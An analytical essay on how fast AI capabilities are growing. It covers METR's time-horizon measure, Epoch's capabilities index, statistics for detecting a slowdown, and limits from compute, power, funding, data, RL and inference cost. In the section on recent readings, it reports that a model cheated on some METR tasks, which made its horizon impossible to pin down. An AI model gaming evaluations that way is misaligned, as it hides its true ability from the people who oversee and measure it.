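If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which means growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the factor would be 10.8. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so calling the change "twice as fast" makes it sound much smaller than it is.

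Using Epoch's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, the two measures can be compared:

| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in a year | Equivalent ECI gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 5 points |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 8.6 points |
| 4 months | 8 times | 15 points |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 17 points |

Yearly growth factors are sensitive to small changes in method. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That raised the yearly factor from about 10 to about 17, although the models had not changed.

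### The break in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the growth rate rising by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by less, 40%, in October 2024. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that the best ECI score rose by roughly 8 points a year before 2024 and 15.5 since. It had not checked these figures against Epoch's own page, but they are consistent with the 90% increase.

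A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit doesn't prove that growth sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, by how well they predicted later scores. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data only, tested it on scores from the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

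They tried this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, growth had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether growth sped up once or is still speeding up.

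A single straight line with no break fitted the WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and labs haven't aimed their recent RL at that kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL works best. Epoch warns that the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

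The exact date of the break deserves little weight. April 2024 was five months before OpenAI previewed o1, so reasoning models can't have caused a change that month. Progress had been unusually flat just before then, which makes any later rise look sharper.

### The latest readings

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate of growth since late 2024 as 14 points a year. This is below the 15.5 reported in the spring, but the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown because the newer estimate covers a later period and leaves out much of the jump when reasoning models arrived. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR found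 that scores on Anthropic's own version also began rising faster.

The time horizon is harder to interpret. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

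METR published results from a new set of tasks on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. Neither measure showed a slowdown at the end of 2026.

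### How many new models it takes to notice a slowdown

On the ECI, a slowdown would make the line of best scores less steep. METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a slowdown would flatten it. Users might not notice, because even if the doubling time went from four months to eight, the time horizon would still grow by a factor of 2.8 each year.

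Noise makes a bend in the trend hard to see. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The model could therefore have been well behind the trend or far ahead of it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which was then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein also described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

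A rough calculation shows how many models an observer would need. Suppose the old trend is known exactly, growth changes on a known date, and a new leading model appears every two months after that. If s is the typical error of one reading and t_k is the number of years from the change to model k, the standard error of the estimated change in growth is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_k t_k^2}}$$

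The change has to be at least 2.8 times the standard error for there to be an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best ECI score at the end of 2025, suggests a typical error of about 2 points. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies an error of about 0.95 doublings.

| Measure | Slowdown | New models needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
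| ECI | From 14 to 7 points a year | 4 | 8 months |
| ECI | From 14 to 10.5 points a year | 7 | 14 months |
| Time horizon | Doubling time from 4 to 8 months | 7 | 14 months |
| Time horizon | Doubling time from 4 to 5.3 months | 11 | 22 months |

Real observers will usually need longer to detect a change because they have to estimate the old trend and guess when it changed. A test with more long tasks would let them detect a change in the time-horizon trend sooner. A speed-up takes as long to confirm as a slowdown of the same size, so neither the disappointment with GPT-5 nor the excitement about Opus 4.6 could have shown by itself that the pace had changed.

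Waiting for a few more models before declaring a slowdown would have prevented at least one false alarm. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 almost a year later. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run at the top of the index. An observer in February 2024 could have seen a nearly flat trend and concluded that progress had plateaued. By December 2024, o1 had reached 142.3, almost 16 points above Claude 3 Opus, in less than ten months.

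The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, if every task takes half as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon halves and the trend stays the same. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would affect the trend.

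### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised METR's graph soon after it appeared in 2025. They argued that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, that 50% is an arbitrary pass mark, and that people were treating a result about software as one about AI in general.

The pass mark matters least, since METR's 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate. METR agrees that its figures don't carry over to other work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but widely different horizons.

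The objection about human time is more serious. If a test has five tasks of about an hour, five of about two hours, five of about four hours and so on, a model that masters one more task each month will double its horizon every five months. Its steady gain in correct answers then looks like exponential growth purely because of how the designers spaced the task lengths. The growth is only meaningful if each doubling in length makes a task harder by about the same amount.

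*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models. Over most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of the time humans needed, so Marcus and Davis were too pessimistic about software tasks. But difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

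This may explain part of the 2024 break in METR's trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so the leading models crossed the easy stretch between those dates. Their horizons would have risen sharply even if their ability was improving at a constant rate. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, from about 40 minutes to many hours.

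The ECI has no natural unit. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but whether it is depends on the shape of the curve Epoch chose. A different curve could stretch the top of the scale and make the same results look like a speed-up, or squeeze it and make them look like a slowdown. Test scores alone are much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how much better it is. Epoch's finding is somewhat safer than this suggests because its straight lines also predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to, but those predictions were in ECI points too, so they depend on the same choice of curve.

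### Tests that are easy to check

Labs train their models on tasks that a computer can grade, and researchers build benchmarks from the same kind of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite at one time had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which labs deliberately train for. The article says labs have commercial reasons to train the skills METR measures, but it doesn't accuse them of targeting METR's chart.

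The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index could share a bias. If RL improved checkable skills much more than others, all three would speed up together, and their agreement would be closer to one piece of evidence than three. WeirdML, which least resembles what labs train for, is also the only index without a break in its trend.

Results on less tidy work give this suspicion some support. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. In its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects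 of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Naam calculates that, at 80% success, OpenAI's agents handle internal tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and Google's handle tasks of about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the ECI-based horizons three or four times as long.

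If real work always took ten times as much ability as benchmarks suggest, performance on both would still grow at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart implied. But OpenAI warns that its staff may change which tasks they give to agents as the models improve. If they hand over harder work, the success rate will understate the models' progress. Four months is also short compared with the periods in the table above.

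Scores on some tests of messier work have also risen quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name and no more than 21.3% for any other model in the company's comparison. The evidence so far suggests that AI is improving at both messier work and work that a computer can check, but the evidence that the pace has doubled is much stronger for work that a computer can check.

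Long tests are also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month off to try it. As models improve, the public measures may get less precise when people most want to know whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

Researchers can avoid scales altogether by measuring how much time a better model saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covers only one task, whose result is easy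 to measure, but hours of work are a natural unit. Repeating it with each new model could show whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

Discovery rates are another kind of evidence, and unlike benchmark scores, they have no maximum and don't depend on questions chosen in advance. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, published in METR's *Notes* in August 2026, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such counts need careful interpretation because they also rise when more people search or spend more on computing power. In July 2026, Epoch reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared. Better models probably contributed, but a sudden increase in the number of people looking for vulnerabilities may have contributed too.

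Results in mathematics are fewer but more striking. OpenAI's models first found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems, then less than a year later had settled the unit distance conjecture and a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve the last two, so test designers can't have made them easy, and the models can't have memorised the answers.

That sequence almost rules out a plateau in mathematical ability after 2025. It is much weaker evidence about acceleration, because nobody can say how many times harder a Millennium Prize problem is than an Erdős problem, and labs may have used far more computing power on the later problems. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check, so progress on them doesn't show how fast AI is improving at work that requires judgement.

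## What could slow progress: compute, data and training methods

Test scores and proofs show how fast AI has improved so far. Whether it will keep improving at that speed depends on what causes the improvement and whether labs can keep getting more of it. People who say that scaling will or won't continue are making one claim about how much better a model gets when a lab trains it with more computing power, which researchers have measured, and another about whether labs will be able to get the chips, electricity, money and text they need.

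### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the models' final pretraining losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

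Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it. Chinchilla clearly outperformed an earlier model, Gopher, with the same amount of training compute. It was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a lab with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should increase the two about equally. With ten times the compute, that means a model about three times as large and about three times as much text. The reducible loss, which is everything above E, then shrinks in proportion to

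$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where C is compute. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is −0.154. Since 10 to the power −0.154 is 0.70, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

Suppose a lab starts with a reducible loss of 1.00 and increases its compute tenfold three times. The loss falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34. The gains shrink from 0.30 to 0.21 to 0.15, and each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A sceptic can truthfully say that returns diminish, while an optimist can truthfully say that scaling works, because every step removes 30% of what remains and the loss never stops falling. Both are describing loss, which doesn't directly measure how much more the model can do.

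The fitted numbers later turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart, and estimated E at 1.82 instead of 1.69, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper rounded β enough to distort the predictions. The precision it reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%.

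Under the corrected formula, a model like Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.92, a fall of less than 3%. OpenAI's recent losses are well below the formula's floor of 1.82, but they aren't comparable because OpenAI measures them on different text. Under the original formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss was nearly 0.25, so refitting the same experiments removed about a third of the apparent room for improvement. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how close today's models are to the floor.

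The advice to increase model size and text together has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it. Fitting the formula still involves judgement. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the ranges researchers usually search for the best values are "entirely heuristic".

### Chips and power

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training grew about 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power AI chips provide per dollar has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the fivefold growth in compute.

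The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Labs can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's.

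Another source of growth, longer training runs, may run out sooner. Labs have made runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which has provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and projects that labs will reach that length around 2027.

Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A lab can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a very large data centre takes two or three years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. On the existing trend, a lab would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch thought these delays would push it back to about 2035.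 This slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's budget by 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch made the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company has since committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

Electricity is a more immediate problem. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected power constraints and equipment shortages to delay 30% to 50% of that year's data centre projects, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). American projects totalling at least 16 gigawatts were due to open by the end of the year, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so companies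 had little time left to start the rest. Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting in Romanian, gives Sightline's total as 12 gigawatts, with about a third under construction. It also reports that buyers can wait up to five years for a large transformer, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020.

These figures compare building sites with companies' ambitious announcements. Even 5 gigawatts is more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A better test is whether computing power falls behind its earlier trend, and chip sales had not fallen behind theirs by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Sequoia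 Capital's *AI in 2026* suggested that cloud companies storing new chips in warehouses would be a "telltale sign" of delays.

### Money

The compute for a single frontier training run cost about $500 million by early 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if these investments don't bring in revenue, in which case progress would depend more on better methods.

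Epoch expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. It calculates that once the leading labs have taken over most of the existing supply, spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

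If yearly spending stayed level instead, cheaper chips would still let labs buy 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take almost six years, compared with about 17 months at the fivefold yearly growth of recent training runs. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase like the one since ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Epoch doesn't expect growth to stop suddenly, because labs would keep adding new chips to the ones they already have.

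AI shares, including Alphabet's, fell in autumn 2026 as investors worried about spending. Existing chips keep running when share prices fall, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so projects cancelled that autumn would mostly have added compute in 2028. A long fall would do more damage, because the largest cloud companies were already putting most of their operating profits into AI infrastructure and would need outside funding to spend much more. Demand was strong at least as recently as the spring. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, which suggests that customers wanted more computing power than they could get.

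### Text and its substitutes

To follow the Chinchilla law, labs must find more text for each larger model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, while leading models in early 2025 seemed to use about 15 trillion. Text only needs to grow with the square root of compute, so twenty times as much text would be enough for 400 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, labs would use up the text in a little under four years, around the end of 2028.

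This date depends on how much of the text is worth learning from. Caputo notes that companies were apparently already running into trouble, which would make sense if good text ran out well before the total did. One reader commenting on *Slowdown After 2028* suspects that very large datasets contain far fewer useful tokens than the raw count suggests. The reply is that new text keeps helping, but at an exponentially rising cost. Repeating old text helps less.

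Labs can also make more training text by filtering and rewriting what they find on the web, and by using strong models to write training text for weaker ones, a process called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with about 3% of that model's training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. These methods have increased the supply of training data considerably, but because DistilBERT was copying an existing model, it doesn't show that a frontier model can learn something new from text that other models wrote.

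### How much a model learns from reinforcement learning

RL needs tasks more than text, so labs can use it to work around a shortage of data. But Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL teaches a model very little per unit of compute. In pretraining, the model is given the correct token after each prediction. Each correct token provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well.

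In RL on a task that either succeeds or fails, the model may generate thousands of tokens before it receives a result. That result provides at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if the model had an even chance of success. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, each result provides about half a bit on average, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt. Ord guesses that the longest tasks labs wanted to train on in 2025 took a million tokens or more, so RL on them supplied on the order of a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same compute.

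Ord calls these upper limits. A grader can give partial marks, which carry more information than a pass or fail. One bit about whether a program works may also be more useful than the exact wording of a stranger's online comment. He accepts that RL has produced impressive results, but thinks its inefficiency will result in narrow gains. Pretraining taught GPT-3 and GPT-4 many things nobody had planned, whereas RL mainly improves the skills a lab chooses to train.

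His prediction that gains would be narrow has held up fairly well, since the 2024 speed-up appeared in mathematics and programming but not in WeirdML. But Anthropic's pace roughly doubled the following year, so it would have been wrong to infer from his figures that AI progress as a whole was about to slow.

Ord has also compared RL with inference compute, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the comparison. Letting the model think with a hundred times more compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using a hundred times more compute for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from a hundred times more inference compute.

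Epoch replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. In one set of smaller experiments, a better RL method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1, when RL was a small part of the cost of training. We find this reply convincing about the figure of 10,000, but it doesn't remove the broader problem that labs could increase RL cheaply only while they were spending very little on it.

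### Whether the gains came from spending more on each answer

A lab pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model, and Ord points out that it can't spread the cost of inference over more answers. If most of the recent progress came from letting models think for longer, progress could stop when an AI's work costs as much as a person's.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising costs aren't enough to show that models rely on inference scaling (using more compute for the same task), because models also do larger tasks than before. Suppose a model does a two-hour task for $20 that a person would do for $200, and a newer model does a 20-hour task for $200 that a person would do for $2,000. The cost has risen tenfold but is still 10% of the human price, so the same kind of improvement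 can happen again. If the newer model had needed $1,500, it would have lost most of its price advantage.

Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first, sustainable kind. It allows for exceptions such as the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the gain probably came from using much more compute relative to the human cost. The charts in its post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of progress occurred. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running the models has doubled faster than their time horizon.

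The cost of a given ability also falls quickly after a model first achieves it. In Epoch's example, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and by December a newer one needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch adds that small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere, so costs may fall more slowly for real work. Customers who always want the newest abilities will keep paying the high initial price.

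More recent figures show efficiency and demand both rising. In November 2026 Epoch reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power behind it had grown 2.6 times. But OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month, measured at the prices customers pay. That rate can't last long, since a year of it would multiply their use by about 4,000. Heavy use takes chips away from other work, and in 2025 OpenAI's compute was already split about evenly between serving users and research (including training).

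### Better methods and automated research

Labs can get around a shortage of compute by finding ways to use less. Epoch's author defines software progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. His best guess is that this requirement falls tenfold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If he is right, better software has recently contributed more to AI progress than the fivefold yearly growth in compute.

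Other estimates differ even more, partly because they measure different things. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how much less compute newer models need to match a level that earlier ones reached, and finds that the requirement falls by a factor of about 16 to 60 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts only changes to the core learning algorithm. Its author, who says he is no expert on the subject, credits the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, plus perhaps another tenfold improvement since 2018. The highest figures may overstate progress at the frontier, because catching up is easier when a lab can learn from a better model.

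Some of what looks like software progress may depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study discussed by Epoch, compared Transformers with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more. The same invention therefore became more valuable as labs scaled up, and anyone measuring efficiency each year could have mistaken this for a stream of new inventions. If so, software progress would slow when compute growth did. The evidence is thin, though, because the study draws conclusions about training runs 100,000 times larger than its own, which used at most 10^18 operations.

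In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of openly available models to estimate a near-maximum score for each amount of pretraining compute, one that only 2% of models should beat. On four of six benchmarks, the estimates from one period still held for models released in the next, but in mathematics the maximum kept rising. This suggests that better training after pretraining can make up for a lack of compute in some subjects but not others. However, most of the periods lasted only three months, and the last ended in March 2025, so the comparison could have missed gradual improvement.

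AI systems that do research might find better methods much faster, but how much this helps depends on what limits research now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) frames the question in terms of complements, which are inputs that are much more useful together than apart. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. They would also need chips to run on, and the lab would need more chips and data to train a model with the methods they find.

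*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a formula in which the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. In the same formula, research also becomes ten times as fast for the same compute by the time AI surpasses top human experts. The square-root relationship and the tenfold speedup are both assumptions that the model requires.

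Anthropic provides the best real test so far, because its pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute and METR saw no serious bottleneck ahead. Compute growth therefore doesn't determine the speed of progress by itself. But Anthropic's compute was still growing fast, so its experience doesn't show what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

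Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of a lab's methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues add the observation that the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive

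$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\ln R}{dt}$$

where Y is the time horizon, R is all the compute a lab uses for research and training, and c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14. If labs stopped increasing their spending and relied on cheaper chips, compute would grow at about a quarter of its recent rate, and the horizon would take about 28 months to double.

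Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would if the past trend continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the improvement happens after compute growth slows.

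Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

The model looks less secure after 2026. Growth in the time horizon wasn't steady, since it had already sped up in 2024. The model also assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out any speed-up from AI researchers and makes Anthropic's speed-up hard to explain. The predicted delays are therefore most plausible if experiments become the main bottleneck again.

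Research compute could also stop growing altogether, and models differ on what would happen then. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of the time horizon would gradually fall towards zero. Under the formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, progress would continue at the same pace and then speed up, because better AI gets more out of each chip.

### Signs that a limit has begun to bind

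Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy use can all keep growing on trend until 2030. It identifies a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Several of these would be hard to tell apart from headlines alone. For example, chip sales might slow because factories can't make more chips or because customers don't want more, but the price of renting chips would rise in the first case and fall in the second.

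| Limit | What would show that it had begun to bind | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The computing power of chips sold grows more slowly than 2.5 times a year, while rental prices rise | Anyone |
| Power | Companies store new chips because they have nowhere to run them | Chip buyers, and later their shareholders |
| Money | Cloud companies cut their spending plans, while rental prices fall | Anyone |
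| Text | Large training runs end with a higher loss than smaller runs predicted, and adding new text closes the gap | Labs |
| Efficiency of RL | Ten times more RL barely raises scores when the length of answers stays the same, even with the newest methods | Labs |
| Cost of inference | From one leading model to the next, the cost of a task rises as a share of what a person would charge | Outside evaluators |
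| Compute for experiments | Labs use many more AI researchers, but the training compute needed for a given score falls no faster | Mostly labs |

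## The 2024 claims of a scaling wall, checked against later data

In November 2024 many people in the AI industry thought that one of these limits had begun to constrain progress. News organisations reported that larger training runs were producing smaller improvements than before, and investors, scientists and executives argued for weeks about whether AI had hit a wall. Nearly all of them had money or a reputation at stake, and the labs kept secret the most useful evidence, the pretraining losses of their newest models. OpenAI published its pretraining losses on November 22, 2026, so readers can now check the arguments against them.

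### What people said in late 2024

The argument began when The Information reported that Orion, a large unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, and that some people at OpenAI doubted progress would continue. Days later, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies in general were getting less out of scaling, as Time recounts. The Star's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* described a "quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley" that breakthroughs might be slowing. The claim that Orion would improve on OpenAI's earlier models by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 is a good forecast because anyone could test it once the model came out.

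Sutskever said that the gains from making models bigger had reached a plateau. In December he said at NeurIPS, a large research conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to train on. As a forecast, his claim means that the loss of the best pretrained models would fall much more slowly than before. He gave no date, and he didn't predict that AI as a whole would slow, since he expected labs to find something else to scale.

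Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, said that more computing power no longer brought the same "intelligence improvements". The natural test is whether the next tenfold increase in compute raises benchmark scores by less than the last one did. The answer turned out to depend on whether compute means only what a lab uses for pretraining or everything it uses, and Andreessen and Horowitz didn't say which they meant.

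Marcus told Time that AI had finally "hit a wall," adding, "Now it seems like we are stuck." He said the labs had based predictions on what they took to be mathematical laws, and their systems weren't meeting those predictions. His claims imply that new models would have higher losses than scaling laws predicted and that AI would improve much more slowly during 2025.

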